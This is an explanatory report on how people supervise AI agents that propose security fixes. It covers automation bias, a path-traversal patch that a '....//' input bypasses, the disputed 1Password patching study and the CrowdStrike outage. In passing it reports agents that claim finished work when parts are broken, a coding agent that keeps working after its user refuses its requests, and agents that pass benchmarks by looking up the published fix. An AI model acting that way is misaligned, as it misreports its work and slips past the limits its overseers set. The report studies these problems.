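Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring, a related effect, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both and argues that supervising agents makes these effects hard to resist. Supervisors have a lot of fast-moving information to follow, and overloaded people tend to use mental shortcuts.

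Anchoring is especially harmful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose someone asks the clinic manager how to deal with the flaw in the booking server. She may think first of the vaccination campaign and rule out anything that risks an outage that week. If she instead starts by reading that the flaw is critical and that the agent recommends patching now, she may only ask herself whether she has grounds to object, which makes the campaign easier to forget.

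The shortcuts people use are often reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Plans and passing tests are usually good signs, but plans can omit side effects and tests can miss flaws. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

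Better agents don't necessarily make supervision easier. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An administrator who installs updates by hand learns which programs tend to break and which department reports problems first. If an agent installs the updates instead, the administrator stops learning these things but may still have to approve the agent's plans.

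Failures also become rarer as the agent improves. Suppose an administrator reviews ten proposals a week. If one in 200 is bad, they will see a bad one about every 20 weeks. If the agent improves until only one in 2,000 is bad, they will see one about every four years. The organisation is much safer overall, but the administrator now has to recognise something they may never have seen.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Many of these findings are about different tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, so it is an inference that months of approving an agent's security fixes would have the same effect.

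The inference is stronger for administrators who once did the work, because they have skills to lose, than for home computer owners who never knew how to assess a patch. Mitchell and colleagues raise a different concern about newcomers, who may never learn enough to correct an agent if they rely on it from the start.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on human feedback and evaluate agents using user behaviour. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training and evaluation could favour such summaries, making careless approval still more likely. The mechanism is credible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not measure it.

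Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. Feedback on mistakes can also be slower. Someone who follows a bad search result often finds out within a minute, but someone who approves a weak patch may see no problem for a year because no attacker happened to try it, and so come to believe that approving it was fine.

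### Willingness and ability to act

Security requests usually interrupt something the person cares about more. Cranor notes that people who see delay as worse than the security risk will tend to ignore the message. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing the agent produced. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

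Approving without reading can be a rational use of a non-expert's time. Suppose one proposal in 200 is bad and would cause a $20,000 outage, each proposal takes five minutes to read carefully, and the administrator's time costs $60 an hour. Reading 200 proposals takes about 17 hours and costs $1,000, which is worth spending if the administrator recognises the bad proposal when they read it. If they would recognise only one bad proposal in 20, they have to read 4,000 proposals for each one they catch, which costs $20,000, as much as the outage they prevent.

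Poor understanding can itself cause inattention, so telling the administrator to concentrate harder won't help much unless they can also learn to recognise bad proposals. The administrator will also catch bad proposals less often as the agent improves. If only one proposal in 2,000 is bad, an administrator who recognises half of the bad ones has to read an average of 4,000 for each one they catch.

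Refusing a recommendation is often harder than approving it and letting the work continue. After a refusal, the vulnerability stays open until someone finds another remedy, and the person who refused may have to explain why. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six percent worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

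Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues note that agents normally try another approach after a refusal, which is useful if the person objected only to one command but alarming if they objected to the whole idea.

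Even someone who makes the right choice can carry it out badly. Cranor distinguishes a mistaken plan from a lapse, such as forgetting a step, and a slip, such as pressing the wrong button. An administrator who forgets the last 50 laptops and clicks "Mark as applied" has had a lapse. Cranor also describes people who complete an action but can't tell whether it worked. This is especially hard to tell with security fixes, because a laptop usually looks the same whether or not the vulnerability is gone.

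### What training and experience change

Training the people who approve recommendations should help most with understanding. Cranor expects people with security experience to follow complicated instructions better than novices do, and the Aegis4All results weakly support this. Specialists are also less likely to misread a severity score or miss a gap in a proposed patch.

But experience also brings familiarity, which is one of the things that reduce attention. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference persisted after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems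 also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action more freely than other developers did.

The survey results are evidence against the idea that a lecture on past disasters will make people read approval requests. They don't show that awareness makes people careless. The survey took place at a single point in time, and people who approve freely may be more aware because they run into more incidents.

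Experienced users may instead be supervising differently. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In effect, they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening. This could be a better use of their attention when mistakes develop slowly and are easy to undo, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in under a second.

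Experts are also subject to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI, especially when working slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Security work spans many neighbouring fields, so a network specialist who is excellent at judging firewall rules may be poor at judging a patch to a database program, yet still feel qualified to approve both.

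Expertise can cause the opposite error. Cranor warns that experts may second-guess a correct warning and underestimate the risk. An administrator who has seen dozens of "critical" alerts come to nothing may postpone an important update that a novice would have installed. When recommendations are nearly always right, a little knowledge could therefore make the outcome worse.

Mitchell and colleagues propose training in attention and skill as well as knowledge. People would regularly do the underlying work without AI, learn to recognise when their concentration is flagging, and rotate between tasks. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. If an administrator approves 15 of 20 planted bad proposals, the organisation learns how often that reviewer misses errors, which no approval rate could reveal, and it can repeat the test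 after training to check for improvement.

An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers would have to make sure that a fake recommendation never reached a real machine if a reviewer approved it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A reviewer who knows that their job depends on catching planted errors might start refusing anything unfamiliar, including urgently needed patches.

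## Why a proposed fix is hard to check

Even a trained, attentive reviewer can approve a bad fix, because a bad fix often passes every test that anyone runs. A correct fix has to close every route to the flaw, leave the rest of the program working as intended, and add no new flaw. The easiest check is to repeat the known attack, but this tests only one route to the flaw.

### How a fix can fail

Suppose the clinic's patients upload documents to the booking server, and staff open them through this Python function:

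```python
def open_upload(name):
    return open("/srv/uploads/" + name)
```

In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder". Anyone who asks for `../records.csv` gets a file from outside the uploads folder, in this case the patient records. An agent finds the flaw and proposes deleting those characters before opening the file:

```python
def open_upload(name):
    name = name.replace("../", "")
    return open("/srv/uploads/" + name)
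```

A developer tests the fix and finds that an ordinary file, `letter.pdf`, still opens and the known attack no longer works. But the fix has blocked only that attack and left the flaw in place. An attacker can ask for `....//records.csv` instead. The function deletes the `../` in the middle, and the remaining characters join to make `../records.csv`.

Another possible patch refuses any name that contains a slash. It closes the flaw and passes the same two tests, but it also prevents staff from opening files in subfolders, such as `2026/letter.pdf`. A sound patch would work out the requested file's full location and refuse only files outside the uploads folder. To see why this is better, a reviewer has to know both how attackers disguise file paths and how the clinic stores its documents.

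*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a real case from PHP, a language for building websites. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two end points, crashed when one end point was an empty list. The maintainers corrected the faulty check. A more defensive patch makes the function refuse certain mixtures of numbers and text, some of which PHP deliberately accepts. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests PHP had at the time. Only a test that the maintainers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

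A patch can also add a new flaw. In 2026, Linux maintainers fixed a serious vulnerability known as Copy Fail. Their first fix contained an off-by-one error, a miscount that can make a program read or write just past the end of its data. They had to correct it in a later change.

### 1Password's study of 6,080 patches

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) measured how often AI models produce each kind of faulty fix. The researchers, who work at the password manager company 1Password, chose six vulnerabilities disclosed that spring, too recently for the models to have learned the answers in training. They included Copy Fail and flaws in Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six were difficult, in that the maintainers' own fixes had changed several files, functions or code paths.

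The two models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5. Each attempted each vulnerability 540 times, under three working arrangements and nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix, which left 6,080 patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

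- 26.0% closed the vulnerability cleanly.
- 20.1% closed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

By the study's count, only 4.5% of the patches added a new vulnerability, so most patches in the last group failed to fix the original one.

More than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous component without removing it. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into software, user input could reach a component that runs text as code. The models often neutralised selected characters in the input, much as the clinic's patch deletes `../`. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted version, so it no longer matters which characters get through.

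The models' success depended heavily on what the prompt said about the cause of the flaw and how to fix it.

| Guidance in the prompt | Closed the vulnerability | Closed it cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

The middle column is the broader measure, which counts a patch as a success even if it changed the program's behaviour. (1Password's own summary gives 15% as the clean rate with wrong guidance, which looks like the broader figure. The 7.4% comes from a Japanese account of the revised paper, 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*.)

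On either measure, wrong guidance was much worse than none. Non-experts may give wrong guidance in good faith. For example, a clinic manager who has read that oversized files cause this sort of problem might tell the agent to limit upload size. She can't count on the agent to correct her. 山下 reports that models sometimes followed wrong guidance even after their own tools had found evidence against it.

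### The dispute over the results

In September 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published a reply, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits also reanalysed 3,067 patches, leaving out those that seemed to copy the published fix, and found that 86% blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

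The 86% and the 26.0% are compatible because the first counts patches that stopped one particular attack, while the second counts only patches that closed every known route and left the program's behaviour unchanged. The clinic's `replace` patch would pass the first test and fail the second. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits itself warned that blocking an exploit falls well short of a full repair.

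The complaint about prompts is fair if the goal is to measure how well the models can patch. The researchers chose how many of the nine prompts were misleading, and the average depends on that choice, so 26.0% is not an estimate of how often patches succeed in ordinary use. But misleading prompts can't explain all the failures, because the clean rate was still only 31% when the guidance was correct. The misleading prompts may also be the most informative part of the study for someone who wants to know what happens when a non-expert directs the agent.

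The grading also had problems. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is openly hostile, but it takes useful figures from the paper. The automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail as correct, including its off-by-one error. Of 783 patches for that flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

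The prompts probably made the models look worse than they are, while the grading errors on Copy Fail made them look better. The true figure could be higher or lower than 26.0%, and the decimal place adds little information.

Both sides also had something at stake. 1Password was launching a research team. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project that uses AI to help repair open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised two of the project's patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of all three 1Password researchers. (Hussain used to work there too, and is also critical of the study.)

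1Password responded that it meant to imitate constraints developers plausibly face, such as default settings, cost limits and mistaken information about the cause. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the models could produce, and suggests testing whether stronger verification changes the outcome. It has kept the headline figures and released all 6,480 patches so others can regrade them.

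### What would count as a correct fix

Le and colleagues tackled the grading problem with tests written by people who know each program. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and put each AI patch through four checks:

1. Does the program still build?
2. Does the input that used to crash it still do so?
3. Do the project's existing tests still pass?
4. Do the tests that the maintainers added with their own fix pass as well?

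The fourth check is the strictest because maintainers often write these tests to cover inputs similar to the one that caused the problem and to confirm that legitimate uses still work.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

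With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. But nearly every patch, good or bad, passed the existing tests. This should worry developers without security training, because passing those tests is usually their main evidence that a fix works.

*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of 213 tasks, shows a similar gap. Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when checks covered both security and intended behaviour. Some patched programs no longer crashed but printed malformed output or decoded data wrongly. Neither benchmark uses 1Password's prompts or graders, so the gap between stopping an attack and fixing the flaw is much better established than the 26.0% figure.

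Maintainers' tests can be wrong about a patch too. A test may require one particular result when another would have been acceptable, and no set of tests covers every input. Grading can also go wrong for trivial reasons. Le and colleagues describe a case in which an agent wrote a correct fix and added its own test to a file the maintainers had also changed. The grading software couldn't insert the maintainers' test, so it recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to 32% of cases in a run until the researchers began restoring the test files before grading. Other agents got undeserved passes by finding the published fix on the web or in the project's history.

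Even perfect tests check only what somebody thought to specify. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that programs and their specifications never state exactly what people want. The code of `open_upload` doesn't show whether the clinic uses subfolders on purpose. Ordinary programming has the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The agents that wrote them dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

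Newer models are better at patching. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' new tests rose by about 17 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7. According to Wheeler, the best agent on PatchBench solved 59% of the 213 tasks, but 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that 1Password did not test stronger models such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 1Password's results are therefore a poor guide to the best current systems, which may well do better on the same six flaws.

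A non-expert choosing a product can't grade its patches but can ask how someone else graded them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking the vendor whether a patch counts as a success if it only stops the crash or must also pass the maintainers' tests, and whether the agent could look up the answers. An agent advertised at 90% on the first measure may score 61% on the second.

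### Whether checking is easier than writing

Human approval makes sense partly because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a door without knowing how to cut keys. The 1Password researchers doubt that checking is easier for complex vulnerabilities. Wheeler quotes their argument that judging a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

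To be sure that a patch closes every route to a clinic's patient records, the reviewer has to know what the routes are. Finding them means reading the surrounding code and thinking like an attacker. Someone who has done that already knows roughly what the fix should be, and writing it may take only a few more minutes. The reviewer also has to work out how the agent's patch differs from that fix, a step they could skip by writing the patch themselves.

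Having a person review patches can cost far more than generating them. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 to generate and automatically check one patch with ChatGPT 5.5, and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If one patch in four is clean, a clean patch costs around $8 to $11, but somebody still has to identify it. If a careful review takes two hours and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, reviewing all four costs $480.

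Checking fixes slows researchers down too. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check without correctly fixing the vulnerability. Identifying these patches by hand took so much effort that the team ran each configuration only once.

But the argument applies to complex flaws, and many flaws are simple. Wheeler notes that many fixes affect one line or a few neighbouring lines. Veracode, a company that tests software security, told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. The standard fix is to send the user's text to the database separately from the command, and a developer can learn to recognise this in an afternoon. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view, is harder to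 patch because there may be several ways to exploit the same flaw.

Changes to settings can be even easier to check. If the flaw is a database that accepts connections from the whole internet, the reviewer can try to connect from outside after the change. One failed attempt doesn't prove that every outside route is closed, but it is much better evidence than a passing test is for a patch to complicated code. With a software maker's official update, the administrator usually only has to confirm that the right version is installed, and relies on the maker to have judged the patch.

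Tests also make it much easier to reject a bad patch than to confirm a good one, because a single successful attack shows that a patch is bad, while even a thousand failed attacks only make it more likely to be sound. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta (2025), takes advantage of this by checking AI patches with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and with differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave. A computer can do both overnight. Fuzzing might well have produced `....//records.csv`, but that input wouldn't have crashed the program, so somebody would have had to specify in the test that opening the patient records counts as a failure.

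The people who wrote a program can also check patches with less effort than outsiders, because they already understand the code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that after a first week covering 19 projects, maintainers had accepted 37 contributions prepared by specialists into their software, though some were new tests and tools rather than security fixes. People who know the code can still get a fix wrong, as happened with the first fix for Copy Fail. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx also replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which contained a flaw that let a user crash the server. These two cases are too few to establish how often experts fail, and the 1Password study did not test human programmers on the same tasks.

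The argument is therefore strongest when a non-expert has to check a complex patch, because they would first have to acquire nearly all of the necessary understanding. It is weak for a one-line fix that follows a familiar pattern. But telling these cases apart can itself take expertise. The `replace` patch, for example, adds only one line and looks easy to check.

### A service the buyer cannot judge

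Most people learn to choose well by seeing how their choices turn out. A diner, for example, can judge a restaurant after eating there. But buyers can't judge the quality of some services even afterwards. Economists call these services credence goods, and car repair is a common example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

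The protection a security fix provides is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. A year without a break-in may mean only that no attacker came. Suppose 100 clinics each install a fix, 80 of the fixes are sound, and each unsound fix has a 10% chance of leading to a noticeable attack within a year. After a year, all 80 clinics with sound fixes and about 18 of the 20 with unsound ones will have seen no attack through the flaw. Since 80 of those 98 clinics have sound fixes, a year without a noticeable attack raises a clinic's confidence in its fix only from 80% to about 82%.

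The disruption a fix causes is much easier to notice than whether the fix works. If staff can't open documents, the manager will hear about it within hours. She therefore gets quick, reliable feedback about broken features and almost none about security. If she chooses between agents based on experience, she will tend to favour the one whose fixes never cause trouble, even if those fixes do nothing.

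In markets for credence goods, the seller often diagnoses the problem, supplies the remedy and reports that it worked. A security agent may do all three. This is a problem even if the agent has no motive to mislead, because an agent that misunderstands a flaw may well base its test on the same misunderstanding. An agent that thinks of the clinic's flaw as "names containing `../`" would write the `replace` patch, test it with `../records.csv` and truthfully report that the test passed.

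### How much a reviewer adds

The value of an approval step depends on how much more often the reviewer approves sound fixes than unsound ones. Suppose two reviewers each assess another 100 proposed fixes, of which 80 are sound and 20 unsound. Both approve 95% of the sound fixes. The first also approves 85% of the unsound ones, perhaps because of automation bias or because those fixes look fine, while the second approves only 20%.

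| | Sound fixes approved | Unsound fixes approved | Unsound share of approved fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| First reviewer | 76 | 17 | 18% |
| Second reviewer | 76 | 4 | 5% |

The first reviewer is barely better than no reviewer, because they reject four sound fixes along with three unsound ones, and each sound fix they reject leaves a vulnerability open for longer.

The effect of a review follows from a simple rule:

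unsound ÷ sound after review = (unsound ÷ sound before review) × (u ÷ s)

Here u is the share of unsound fixes that the reviewer approves, and s is the share of sound ones. For the second reviewer, 20 ÷ 80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.95 gives about 0.053, or 4 unsound fixes for every 76 sound ones. If u and s are equal, the unsound share is the same after review as before, however strict the reviewer is. Someone who approved 20% of sound and unsound fixes alike would reject 64 of the 80 sound fixes, and 20% of the approved fixes would still be unsound.

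The share of approved fixes that are unsound also depends on the quality of the proposals. In the 1Password study, only 26 in 100 fixes were clean. If proposals were sound at that rate, about 37% of the fixes that the second reviewer approved would be unsound, as would 72% of those that the first reviewer approved. A reviewer who is good enough for routine fixes may therefore be far from good enough for complex ones.

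Training the first reviewer to match the second could take years. Reducing the number of unsound fixes that reach that reviewer may be quicker. Suppose automated attacks, run overnight, rule out 12 of the 20 unsound fixes and none of the sound ones. The remaining eight are probably the hardest to recognise, so assume the first reviewer approves them all, along with 76 sound fixes. Just under 10% of the approved fixes (8 of 84) are then unsound, about half the share when the same reviewer works without these tests.

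## How security fixes conflict with running systems

A fix that closes the vulnerability and passes every test can still disrupt work if the timing is wrong. If a hospital installs such a fix during a busy morning, doctors may lose access to patient records while the computers restart.

### What a fix can interrupt

Security fixes most often interrupt a running system by requiring a restart. Many updates take effect only when a program or computer restarts, and the service is down in the meantime unless a second machine can take over. *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven administrators at companies with offices in Germany. One had replaced a version of the Solaris operating system that needed long downtime for updates with a version that could update almost without stopping and easily undo a bad update.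 Updates went from three times a year to once a week, which suggests that downtime had been the main obstacle.

Other programs may depend on the old version of the software being updated. *Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) quotes an administrator whose software runs on Java and .NET, two platforms that many business programs need. The makers of that software tend to be one or two releases behind the platform, so installing the newest release could stop the software working. Servers also depend on each other. One of the administrators in Germany had to restart his systems in the right order because some needed others to be available when they started.

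A conflict can also appear long after a patch comes out. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes a Microsoft patch for Windows 2000 that was harmless for four months, until Microsoft released a large collection of updates called Service Pack 2. Installing the patch then disabled many of those updates. Testing the patch on the day it came out could not have revealed this conflict.

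Organisations therefore restrict when people can make changes. A maintenance window is a period set aside for work that may interrupt a service, often at night or at the weekend. Li and colleagues interviewed 17 administrators, of whom 12 updated machines outside working hours and 13 kept to a predictable schedule. During a change freeze, an organisation forbids all but emergency changes, as a shop might in the weeks before Christmas.

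Certification requirements can prohibit a change no matter when it is scheduled. Beattie and colleagues note that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require systems certified for certain medical purposes to have known configurations. A patch changes the configuration, so a hospital may have to leave a scanner's computer unpatched until the manufacturer or regulator accepts the new version.

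*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a computer controls physical equipment, a wrong automated response can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. An administrator can unblock a network address in seconds, but restarting a pump doesn't undo whatever happened while it was off. The paper cites a US standard for industrial control systems that limits automated containment to actions that human operators have vetted. The warning is reasonable, although the researchers did not test their system in a plant.

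### How administrators decide

Professional administrators mostly want to install security updates. Li and colleagues surveyed 102 of them in the United States in 2017, and 97 regularly installed security updates. But 96 of the 98 who answered a question about bad updates had encountered at least one. Of those 96, 54 encountered them infrequently, 36 found a problem every few update cycles, and six found problems in most cycles.

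Most respondents tested updates before installing them everywhere. The most common method, used by 43, was a staged rollout. Administrators often left the servers that run the business until last. This protects the service, but those servers are often the ones that attackers can reach from the internet. When an update did cause trouble, 48 respondents would uninstall it and 35 would restore an earlier copy of the software or system. Both methods get people working again but may bring back the vulnerability the update fixed.

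Tiefenau and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 67 administrators, most of them in Europe. Stability had been an obstacle to updating for 91% and downtime for 88%. All but one agreed that timely security updates matter, but nine said they took more than a month to install an update on all their systems. About 55% considered problems after installation a minor concern because they are infrequent. Administrators may be worrying about rare problems, though the problems may be rare partly because that worry makes them careful.

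Administrators often make these decisions informally. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of 220 administrators, in which 68.0% said they never or only sometimes carried out a formal risk assessment when deciding which patches to prioritise, and 65.8% said the same about calculating downtime. Over a quarter looked after software that its maker no longer supported. The alternative to an agent that ignores operational constraints is therefore more often a decision based on experience, habit and advice from online forums than a careful calculation.

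All three surveys recruited volunteers, many of them through online forums. People who discuss updates in their spare time are probably more careful with them than the average administrator, so ordinary practice may be worse than these results.

Administrators don't always have the final say on updates. One respondent told Li and colleagues that installing updates before convincing management would get them fired. Another said their company had chosen to update less often to avoid introducing problems. Someone who is able to click "approve" on a change may therefore still lack the organisation's permission to make it.

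### Why an agent can miss these constraints

The subjects of these studies were all people, so applying the findings to AI agents is an inference. That inference is fairly safe, because much of the information administrators rely on is not stored on the machines an agent inspects.

Some of what an agent needs to know before updating a system isn't written down. Among the administrators surveyed by Tiefenau and colleagues, 39% had only informal guidelines for updates and 19% had no defined process. Small companies were less likely to have a written process. One person Li and colleagues interviewed described a legacy system that only "Jeff the sysadmin" knew how to run. An agent could read every file on that system without learning that nobody should restart it while Jeff is away.

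Other teams hold much of the information needed to schedule a patch. One administrator emails a machine's users to ask what time would suit them. The *Not as easy as just update* survey summarises earlier research by Dissanayake and colleagues, who examined 132 delayed patches at two healthcare organisations over four years and found that some delays came from policies and schedules that kept important services available. An agent comparing version numbers can't tell whether an update has been deliberately postponed or forgotten.

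Some constraints become visible only when something breaks. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 56 of the 102 administrators learned of at least some update problems through complaints from users or clients, and 21 through monitoring. An agent that checks only whether a server is running may report a successful update even though the accounts department can no longer print invoices.

Giving the agent access to calendars, maintenance records and past complaints would help. The agent may also be better than a person at collecting public warnings, because the administrators in the same survey used a median of five kinds of source to learn about updates. But there may be no warnings on the day a patch is released. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches that had no known issues at release. Administrators later reported problems online, and Microsoft issued several corrections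 and changed its guidance.

People have gaps in their knowledge too. In a 2001 survey cited in *Not as easy as just update*, 54 administrators rated their understanding of their own systems at about 77% on average. An experienced administrator may at least know whom to ask about the parts they don't understand.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an automatic update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Falcon watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, using a program called a sensor on each one. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it block malicious programs early, but a fault there can crash the whole computer.

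CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes by which CrowdStrike updated the sensor. New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Information about new attack techniques, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, went out separately so that it could arrive quickly. The company classed it as configuration data rather than code, and customers' version settings did not apply to it.

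The faulty update took the second route. It was meant to help the sensor detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file whose rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor had never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

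CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but its automated tests also accepted anything in the 21st position. The program that checked new files before release was designed for a sensor that would supply all 21 values. Four earlier sets of rules had worked in customers' systems, which made the company overconfident.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The file spread so quickly because CrowdStrike did not use staged rollouts for this kind of content. The company has since introduced them and lets customers choose when and where to install such content.

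CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers already crashing each time they started. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* says that some recovered after several restarts. For the others, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, they might also need a long recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage itself made it hard for some organisations to get their keys. Microsoft later released a USB tool that automated part of the work. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

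In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to look for the outage's effects on US hospitals. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly supported patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours. External scans can't show whether staff had found another way to work, so these figures measure disrupted technology rather than harm to patients.

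This update shows how much damage an automatic security change can do when it reaches every machine at once, although no AI agent decided to send it and it did not patch a vulnerability. Asking customers for approval would have been a weak defence. A hospital administrator asked to add "detection for named pipe attacks" could not have seen that a value was missing, since CrowdStrike's own checks had not found it. The request would have helped mainly by causing delay, because anyone who answered it after 05:27 would have avoided the crash.

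### How long to wait for a patch

Delay protects against bad updates, but it also gives attackers more time. Beattie and colleagues tried to find the best moment between the two dangers. As other people install a patch without trouble, the chance that it is secretly faulty falls. As more attackers learn about the vulnerability and share tools for using it, the chance of a break-in rises. Their rule is to patch at the first time t when

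b(t) × B + c ≤ p(t) × D

The letters mean much the same as in the clinic's expected-cost formula, but b and p now change over time, and p is the chance of a break-in if the machine stays unpatched.

If installation costs almost nothing, the rule becomes b(t) ≤ p(t) × D/B, so it depends on how many times worse a break-in would be than a bad patch.

One study examined 136 entries in the CVE catalogue from 1999 to 2001 to estimate how often security patches are faulty and how soon the faults come to light. Of these entries, 24 had no patch to assess. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, about 18%. Half of the problems with those 20 came to light within 17.5 days of the patch's release, and the slowest took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty.

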